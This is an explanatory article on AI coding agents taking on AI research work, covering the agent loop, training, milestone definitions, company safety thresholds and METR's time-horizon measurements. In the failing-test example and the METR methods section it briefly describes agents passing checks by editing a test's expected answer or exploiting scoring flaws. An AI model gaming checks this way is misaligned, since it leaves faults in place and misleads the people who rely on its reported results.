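# From AI coding assistants to autonomous AI developers: milestones, measurements and diverging forecasts

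## How coding assistants became agents that work on AI

AI research and development is all the work of making better AI models, from choosing ideas to writing code, running experiments and training. People did all of this work for most of the field's history, but since about 2023 the leading AI companies have given a growing share of it to their own language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. Two of these companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), have published accounts of this change in their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point of the change as a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, which Anthropic calls recursive self-improvement. The company writes that it has not reached this point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

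Programming came first because the internet holds a great deal of code for models to learn from, and computers can check much of it automatically. AI models are also software, so a tool that helps programmers helps the people who build the tool.

### From finishing lines to running teams

GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, previewed its Copilot assistant in June 2021. Copilot used the code around the programmer's cursor to suggest the rest of the line or the next few lines. The programmer pressed a key to accept the suggestion or kept typing. Copilot never ran the code, so it could not test whether a suggestion worked.

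Chat assistants followed, with ChatGPT in November 2022 and Anthropic's Claude a few months later. A programmer could describe a problem in ordinary English and get back a working function, or something close to one. Anthropic's staff used these early chatbots for short snippets, which they copied into their text editors. The programmer had to move everything between the chat and the program by hand, running each snippet and, if it failed, pasting the error message back into the chat and trying the next answer.

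Engineers then built AI agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the result and act again without a person at each step. Anthropic released its agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February 2025, and OpenAI released Codex CLI that April (Bolin, 2026, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*). Anthropic's records of its own engineers show that the lines of code each engineer added per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed more steeply in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic says its figures overstate the gain in productivity, so the timing of the increases is more informative than their size.

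Many programmers date the real change later, to the last weeks of 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison has collected their accounts, and credits two models released that November, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in February 2026 that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though he allowed for a number of exceptions. Max Woolf, a former sceptic, reported that he tried to break the new models with tasks that would have taken him months, and that they completed them correctly. These are personal accounts rather than measurements, and Willison was looking for posts of this kind. Still, these people had used the earlier tools and could compare them directly with the new ones.

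The number of agents in use grew in 2026. An agent can start other agents, so a person can give a goal to a single agent, which splits the job among subagents working in parallel and combines their results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that a growing number of the company's researchers have four or more agents running at once, including subagents. By mid-August, the agents in its research organisation were working about three workdays for every human workday.

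### The agent loop on a failing test

Suppose a car-hire firm's software has a function that counts the days between two dates. A test (a short piece of code that runs the function and compares the result with the right answer) fails because the function returns 3 instead of 2 for 1 March to 3 March. A programmer types "fix the failing test" and leaves the desk.

1. The agent software sends this request to the model, with a list of the tools on offer: read a file, edit a file, run a command. The model's reply is a call to run the tests.
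2. The software runs them and adds the output to the model's input. Forty-one tests pass and one fails, with the message "expected 2, got 3".
3. The model calls for the file that contains the function. One line adds 1 to the result. The model calls the editing tool to delete that line, then runs the tests again.
4. The date test passes, but a different test now fails. The firm charges for both the first and the last day of a hire, and the billing code had relied on the extra day.
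5. The model edits the billing code so that it adds the day itself, and runs the tests a third time. All 42 pass.
6. The model replies with a short summary and no tool call, and the loop ends.

Line completion would have stopped at the first edit, and in a chat the programmer would have had to find the billing problem themselves. In each pass through the loop, which Anthropic's developer documentation calls a turn, the model produces output, the software carries out any tool calls in it, and the results go back to the model. Answering a question about which files are in a folder takes two or three turns, while reorganising a program's login code can take dozens of tool calls. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the loop as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, which overlap in practice.

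The model does not change while it works. All the information it has gathered about the car-hire software is in its input, which has a maximum length, and a long job fills it up. Agents get round this limit by replacing the older part of the input with a summary, which is called compaction. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025, to do this repeatedly so that it could work on a single task over millions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

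The other feature is the stopping rule. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop stops when Claude judges that the task is complete or that it needs more information. That judgement can be wrong. An agent could also have got the date test to pass by changing the expected answer from 2 to 3, which would have left the fault in place and made the test reject correct code. How long a person can safely leave an agent alone depends on how good the checks are.

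### How a company makes a model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Training starts with pretraining, which is usually the longest stage. The training software gives the model a large batch of text, has it predict each next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a legal contract or a Python program, but it is not yet very good at carrying out tasks.

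Reinforcement learning supplies more of that. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For programming, the grader can be a set of tests like the car-hire firm's. The loop is the same as before, except that success now changes the model. The method works best on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as writing code that has good tests or proofs that a machine can check. This partly explains why models have improved so fast at code and mathematics.

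A large training run ties up an enormous number of chips for weeks or months, so researchers first test new ideas on small models, then on somewhat larger ones, to see whether the benefit holds as size grows. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a big one. In OpenAI's description of the full process, researchers design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. A problem at any of these steps can delay the rest. In Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, researchers described a similar cycle of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses came quickly and implementation took most of the time. If that is right, coding agents began working on the most time-consuming part of the job.

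Compute is the field's word for the amount of calculation that goes into training or running models, and loosely for the chips that do it. It is expensive. Anthropic's bill for chips and the infrastructure around them came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in the field.)

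Better methods can replace some of that spending. Algorithmic progress means reaching the same performance with less computation, through cleaner data, a better model design or a better training procedure. Effective compute is training computation adjusted for algorithmic progress, so doubling an algorithm's efficiency counts the same as doubling the computation.

effective compute = computation performed × efficiency of the algorithms, relative to a chosen starting date

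A company that triples its computation and doubles the efficiency of its algorithms has six times the effective compute it started with. This formula is a simplification, because the efficiency figure depends on which test of performance one holds fixed, and some methods help only in large models. Making more chips takes factories, electricity and money, while finding a better algorithm takes compute for experiments and research work that AI agents can do.

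Anthropic runs a miniature version of this each time it releases a model. It gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. This adds a speed measurement to the failing-test loop. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. 52-fold gains are unlikely on a leading company's real training code, which experts have already spent years tuning. In this test, people also set the goal and the measure of success beforehand, which is part of the work in ordinary research.

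### Six phases of AI research work

Measuring how much of AI research a machine can do requires a list of the tasks involved. O\*NET, the standard database of American occupations, is too coarse. For example, one of its tasks for computer research scientists is to analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in six categories. OpenAI has since adopted the categories for its reporting, and the descriptions below follow OpenAI's wording. The examples trace one imagined project, which tries to improve a model by removing duplicate pages from its training text.

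| Phase | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Choosing to spend a month's compute on cleaner text and to drop a rival idea |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Planning which filters to compare, on which sizes of model, and which score will settle the matter |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the filters and producing the cleaned text |
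| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching the training runs and restarting one after a machine fails |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Working out why the model with cleaner text does worse at arithmetic |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo so that another team can decide whether to adopt the filter |

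Epoch AI's researchers rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 2, a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. The researchers call the ratings quite subjective, and the newsletter where they appeared carries a notice that such posts give only their authors' views. The researchers also point out that the list describes research as humans do it. AI systems that pass on results in other ways might not need the memo.

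Agents have progressed further in some phases than in others. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by these categories, it found that every kind of work had grown between January and August 2026. Technical help and run monitoring had grown markedly, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. That fraction probably understates the agents' part in planning, since a decision takes fewer words than a program. But OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. Performance also varies widely within phases, which is a good reason for having sixty tasks rather than six. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). So the fact that agents began as coding tools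 doesn't mean they have mastered "Build".

The phases that agents speed up least limit how fast a whole project can go. Suppose building and running take nine weeks of a ten-week project, and everything else takes one. If agents do the nine weeks' work in one, the project takes two weeks, a fivefold speedup. If they do it instantly, the project still takes a week, and no further improvement in coding will shorten it. OpenAI expects this pattern in its own work, with the least automatable tasks taking more of researchers' effort and compute becoming a tighter limit as other bottlenecks ease.

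Anthropic thinks the work still left to humans may be less of an obstacle than it looks. By its account, most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are already good at that. Anthropic itself raises the objection that choosing the right problems may matter most. That takes research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing and interpreting their results.

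OpenAI says that it reached one milestone, an "automated research intern", in September 2026, but whether a system has reached a milestone depends on how one defines it and what one measures.

If AI systems can do all six phases, progress might speed up sharply as each generation of models builds a better one, or it might run into limits of compute or ideas. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no consensus on whether progress is more likely to accelerate or level off. The two camps start from different assumptions about how AI research works, and the report warns that new data on automation may not resolve their disagreement.

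## What each milestone on the path requires

People who agree about most of the evidence can still give dates for automated AI research that are years apart, because they are forecasting different events under similar names. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, and writes the blog Planned Obsolescence. In a post there, *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, Cotra estimates that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. (The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the event even odds.)

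Some milestones are defined by the tasks a system can do, others by whether a company would rather give up its people or its AI, and others by how fast AI is improving. A milestone's name doesn't reliably show which kind it is, and a few milestones combine more than one kind.

### Ability on tasks

OpenAI's automated research intern is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so it is unclear how often the intern could fail at a three-day task and still qualify. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend). Supervision could range from approving a plan once a month to correcting the agents every hour, and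 a company could reach this milestone without replacing any of its researchers.

The superhuman coder has much more exact requirements. It comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) set the thresholds in *Timelines Forecast*. An AI company must be able to run thirty agents for every research engineer it employs, using 5% of its computing, and each agent must finish coding tasks thirty times as fast, on average, as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 such agents, each doing in a day what takes its best engineer a month. The tasks include building experiments in any researcher's speciality, but not thinking up the experiments or deciding which ones matter. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that the first superhuman coder would have at least the research taste of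 a median researcher at a leading company, but they did not require it. They also estimated that going from human speed and cost to thirty times better on both would take six or seven months at 2024's rate of progress.

Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, also forecasts two milestones that go beyond AI research. One is a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which equals or beats the best human specialists at "virtually all cognitive tasks". A reader of the project's blog objected that this definition is useless unless "virtually" is defined, since the last few per cent of tasks may be much harder than the rest. A footnote in the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets the threshold at 95% of remote jobs in the United States, which a TED-AI could fully automate given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do all these jobs at once, but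 it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI computing. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worries that this is a bit weaker than the forecasters intended. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt adds the condition that, in any reasonably important field of research, one would rather hire the AI than the top human expert, physical work aside.

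Artificial superintelligence (ASI) has to be twice as far above the best human as the best human is above the median professional, again across 95% of remote jobs. The AI Futures Project measures these distances in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's abilities vary. If the best person in a field is three standard deviations above the median, roughly the best of 700 people, a superintelligence would be nine above it. Fewer than one person in a billion billion would reach that level if ability followed a normal curve. No existing test could distinguish nine standard deviations from seven, so this definition is more useful in a forecasting model than for checking whether an AI has reached the milestone.

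### Willingness to replace people

An AI company has an Automated Coder (AC) when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses much the same wording. Under the exact definition in the AI Futures Model, the company has an AC when AIs without human coders, using 5% of its computing, would advance the project as fast as human coders without AIs. An AC requires far less than a superhuman coder. The company with 200 engineers needs AI that can match those 200 people, while a superhuman coder would require 6,000 agents that are each faster than the best of them.

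A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) adds research taste. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The exact 2025 definition requires the system's research taste to match what the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one. The system must do this with 1% of the company's computing and must also qualify as an AC. The two definitions compare the system with slightly different groups, the world's best researchers and the company's best, but this may matter little at a leading company.

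Cotra's milestones extend the comparison to everyone who works in a field. B is the pace of progress with people and AI together, H is the pace with people alone, and A is the pace with AI alone.

- Adequacy: A is greater than zero, so AI makes some progress unaided.
- Parity: A is greater than H, so losing the AI would hurt more than losing the people.
- Supremacy: A is greater than B, so people slow the work down, as they now do in chess.

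A tool can be very useful and still fall short of adequacy. Tractors multiply a farm's output, but the farm still produces nothing without people.

Greenblatt also forecasts parity, but defines it slightly differently. In his definition, people working "alone" still have the AI of 2020, and "people" means everyone who can program or has done machine-learning research. Both forecasters had earlier used "full automation of AI R&D" for a stricter milestone. For Cotra, it meant that firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress by less than 25%, so A is above 0.75B. For Greenblatt, the slowdown would be only about 5%. The stricter milestone is less likely to be reached by any given date. Greenblatt gave full automation perhaps a 26% chance by the same date he gave parity 30%.

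### Effect on the pace of progress

AI companies' safety policies set thresholds at which the company should take stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has a threshold for automated research that its models can cross in either of two ways. One is by becoming able to fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five.

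The other is "dramatic acceleration", meaning that overall AI capabilities improve twice as fast as before. Anthropic compares the new rate with the one it would otherwise have expected, and also with the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models developed without significant help from AI. Automation, rather than extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring further acceleration.

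Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. If computation still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers' labour has to speed up by more than algorithmic progress does, because experiments also need computing and ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra estimates, with great uncertainty, that researchers must work about ten times as fast to sustain a doubling of overall progress. Anthropic's November 2026 stock-market filing said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already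 has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of AI self-improvement, and OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. Its early indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent, and its late indicator is a generational improvement in models, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI would halt further development at the Critical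 level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the late indicator would trigger a halt too late, after about three years' worth of progress. It also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two, a rough comparison because the companies use different baselines. The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer, since OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or said how many months "several" is. The early indicator could trigger a halt sooner, but only if people agreed on what a superhuman research scientist is.

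Google DeepMind also has separate levels for automating and for accelerating machine-learning research. The documentation for its Gemini 4 Argon model lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

### Hard cases

A system that writes all of a company's code but needs people to choose the projects can be an Automated Coder, and also a superhuman coder if it is fast and cheap enough, because neither definition includes choosing experiments. It is not a Superhuman AI Researcher. OpenAI could call it an automated AI researcher if choosing the projects counts as supervision. Whether it reaches parity depends on what would happen if the people left. If the agents picked mediocre projects and carried on, the company might lose less than it would by losing the agents. If they got stuck within weeks, as Cotra expected of the agents available at the time of the *Six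 Milestones* post, the system would not even be adequate.

The same system could speed up progress enough to cross Anthropic's threshold while people still made every important choice. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR criticised the report for missing the possibility that a substantial acceleration could come before full automation and add to the danger.

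Suppose a company's software work runs at a pace of 100 with engineers and AI together, 20 with engineers alone and 40 with AI alone. Dismissing the engineers would slow the work by 60%, but the company still has an Automated Coder, because AI alone is faster than engineers alone. If the same figures held for all its research, it would also have reached parity, but it would be well short of full automation, which requires AI alone to reach a pace of 75 by Cotra's definition and about 95 by Greenblatt's. It would presumably fail Anthropic's replacement test too, since AI hardly substitutes fully for the staff if the work slows by 60% without them.

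A system that matched average researchers but fell short of the best ones would not qualify as SAR or TED-AI, which both use top people as the standard. It could still reach parity, because a company could run a great many copies of it, and Cotra expects people to remain better at many important subtasks when AI first reaches parity. Anthropic's replacement test covers its entire research staff, so a few irreplaceable people would be enough to keep the system below that threshold. In March 2025, an earlier version of the policy split the AI research threshold into two levels, the first of which required only the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. The July 2026 threshold has no entry-level test, though Anthropic notes beside it that earlier thresholds may be sensible.

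### The objection to counting layoffs

A reader of the AI Futures Project blog called the AC milestone too ambiguous to forecast, because no company faces the choice it describes. A company that gave up either its engineers or its AI would probably fall behind and go out of business, so imagining both choices does not settle whether AC has arrived. The phrase "would rather lay off" is also too broad. Losing the engineers might be a catastrophe, a big setback that the company could manage, or something it had already chosen because their work was no longer worth their pay. Unless companies move through these stages quickly, the reader argued, it is unclear which one the milestone marks. One of the forecasters conceded the weaknesses but wrote that the alternatives they had considered all seemed worse.

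The exact definition resolves part of the objection. It compares two paces of work, so 40 against 20 is enough, even if either pace would ruin the company. Measuring the two paces is a harder problem, because a company has no reason to send all its engineers home for a few months to do it.

Another reader suggested comparing a company's spending on AI with its spending on engineers' salaries instead. When the first approaches the second, the company evidently values the two about equally. This is much easier to observe, but it would probably give the signal too early, because a company can spend more on AI than on wages and still need people to direct it. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, or about $150,000 over a working year, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 a day. Yet over half of the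 agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

Lifland and colleagues now favour a different measure, coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the three, treats a 20-fold uplift as equivalent to AC. An advantage of uplift is that a company can estimate it while it still employs engineers. But the figure of 20 is a judgement, and the full model's median is 32.

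### Different events, different dates

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AC was November 2027. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a date more than four years later. Both could be right, because a company might value AI more than its human coders years before AI does 99% of its research. In one conversation on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt gave separate dates for AI research and for a system that is better than people at any job.

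| Forecaster | Event | Whom the company might still need | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | People who choose and interpret experiments | November 2027 |
| Cotra | AI research parity | People who are still better at some research tasks | Early 2030 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI R&D | Workers outside AI research | About 2030 or 2031 |
| METR | 99% automation of AI R&D | People for the last 1% of the work | About 2032 |
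| Greenblatt | AI that beats all humans on the job | Nobody, as far as skill goes | About 2033 |

The first row is already out of date. In November 2026 Kokotajlo and the other AI Futures Project forecasters moved their SAR forecast to 2027. Since a SAR must also be an AC, their AC forecast can be no later than that.

Subtracting one median from another also overstates the likely wait between two events. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the wait is about 1.75 years. Each step has some chance of taking a very long time, and those chances add up over successive steps and delay the second median.

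A shared definition does not remove every difference of this kind. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland both forecast AC partly by estimating the time horizon it requires. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability. For an 80% success rate, Kokotajlo estimated one year and Lifland estimated 125 years. That difference alone moved the model's date from October 2028 to December 2029. Lifland thought they differed mostly because Kokotajlo believed an AC could be less reliable, and because they counted time differently for tasks that many people do in parallel.

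The step from SAR to TED-AI is more disputed. Lifland and colleagues also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the evidence behind their update concerns only the automation of AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI research may be automated soon, but they doubt that this will be enough, because AI companies may still have to collect data in many other fields.

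## Measuring progress by the length of task an AI can finish

Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed about the time horizon an Automated Coder requires. A time horizon is METR's measure of an AI agent's ability, expressed in hours of human work. Most tests of AI report the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. That score is hard to relate to useful work, and it stops rising once the best models get nearly everything right. A time horizon uses a unit people already understand, and it can compare models as different as GPT-2, which struggled to write a coherent page in 2019, and the agents of 2026.

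A 50% horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent has a 50% chance of completing, not how long the agent runs. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than one long task, because a thousand people could split them up. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem.

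### From timed tasks to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections.

| Collection | Tasks | Time a skilled person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a developer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Research engineering in machine learning |

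One of the shortest tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes about three seconds. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. One eight-hour task is to take a program that tests trading strategies and make it run about thirty times as fast while keeping all its features. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

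METR then hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them after asking them to work as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. For attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. The original study used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and the researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves.

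Each agent attempts every task about eight times in the original study and six times in METR's later work. The scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Human reviewers also check suspicious passes, in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), which is the same as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

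- p is the agent's chance of success on a task.
- t is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- h is the agent's 50% time horizon.
- β is the slope, or how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer.

This is a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. It depends on the logarithm of the time a human needs, so going from ten minutes to twenty has the same effect on the odds of success as going from five hours to ten. METR's software finds the h and β that make the agent's passes and failures most likely. Each task in a family of similar tasks gets less weight, so that twenty variants of one problem don't count as twenty separate problems.

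The 50% horizon is then the point where the curve crosses 50%. At t = h the fraction t/h is 1, and p is one half whatever the slope. For other success rates, METR (2026), in a note that March on its modelling assumptions, gives this formula:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, 1/p − 1 is a quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Anyone can calculate the slope from the two published horizons. METR's report on GPT-5 gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to a summary written on its release (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

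1. The ratio of the two is 137 / 25 = 5.48.
2. By the formula, that ratio equals 4^(1/β).
3. Taking logarithms, β = ln 4 / ln 5.48 = 1.386 / 1.701, or about 0.81.

With h and β known, the curve gives GPT-5 a predicted success rate of about 89% on ten-minute tasks, 66% on one-hour tasks and 26% on eight-hour tasks. It also gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute, but that figure is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

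A 50% chance is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again and keeping the best attempt would therefore help with only about a third of these tasks.

### From two seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2 had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, reached 110 minutes. Between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon of the leading models doubled about every seven months (207 days, 95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate. The researchers trusted the trend more than any single model's figure, because a set of tasks that happened to be easy for AI would raise every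 model's horizon and leave the growth rate roughly unchanged.

The method does not assume exponential growth. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR fits the curves without using release dates, and uses the dates only to plot the resulting horizons against time.

METR revised the task set in January 2026. The new version, *Time Horizon 1.1*, has 228 tasks, 31 of which take at least eight hours, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 stayed the same, but recent growth looked faster.

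| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth since 2024 was already much faster than the long-run trend on the old tasks, so the change of tasks did not create the speed-up. It did make it steeper. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and a line that starts lower and ends higher has a shorter doubling time. METR thinks that the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. (The 2019 figure is a partial exception to the comparison, since METR did not retest the three oldest models and reused their old estimates.)

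In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure. An extra term had made all the curves slightly too shallow, and removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. After the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, already about half of the 24 hours Cotra had forecast in January for the best model at the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called that forecast much too conservative, but did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

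By then the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite. When a model passes nearly everything, the results are not enough to determine whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The updated page still had no estimates for some other strong models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warns that it is not a complete record of the most capable models.

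METR's next update came on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published evaluations of newer models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In the rest of the title, they add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Citing the technology news site The Information, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two faster figures in Time Horizon 1.1. A working week is about 40 hours, which was also the top end (the 80th percentile) of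 Cotra's January range for the end of the year.

### How far off is a month-long task?

Forecasters often extrapolate to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Going from 16 hours to 167 multiplies the horizon by 10.4, which takes log₂(10.4) = 3.38 doublings. The table's starting date is April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

| Doubling time | Time needed | 50% horizon of one month |
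|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 24 months | about March 2028 |
| 131 days | about 15 months | about June 2027 |
| 89 days | about 10 months | about February 2027 |

The slowest and fastest rates give dates 13 or 14 months apart, although all three rates come from METR's data and differ mainly in which years they include. An error in the starting point matters less. If Claude Mythos Preview's true horizon was 8 hours or 32, each date moves by one doubling, which is seven months in the first row and three in the last. Requiring 80% reliability has a larger effect than that error. If the 80% horizon is five times shorter, it needs another 2.3 doublings to reach a month, which takes about 16 months at the slow rate and seven at the fast one.

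GPT-6 Astra reportedly had a 40-hour horizon by November 2026. At seven months per doubling, a horizon that long would not have arrived until about January 2027, so the result fits the faster rates better. The comparison is rough because the task suite had changed and 16 hours was only a lower bound for the earlier model. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach one month in a little over seven months.

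Kwa and colleagues (2025) projected a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031, so even the date in the slow row falls slightly before their range. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends the trend to the same 167-hour month but leaves out every model with a horizon above 16 hours. This avoids the unreliable measurements but ignores the newest models. Its uncertainty bands account for the choice of models but not for errors in METR's tasks, so the true uncertainty is wider. All of these calculations assume a constant doubling time, and forecasters disagree about whether growth will be faster than exponential.

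### Few long tasks and uncertain human times

Long tasks are expensive to build and even more expensive to time. METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in Time Horizon 1.1, and estimated the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours. *How to game the METR plot* objected that just 14 tasks fell in the range that determined a recent model's score, so one or two extra successes could raise its horizon significantly. Most of the 14 involved cybersecurity or machine learning, which AI companies train their models to do. On this view, a rising horizon partly reflects which skills the companies chose to train.

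A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. When METR recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without publicly available tasks, which the model might have seen in training, it dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at this kind of optimisation work. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5 to 10%. METR regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

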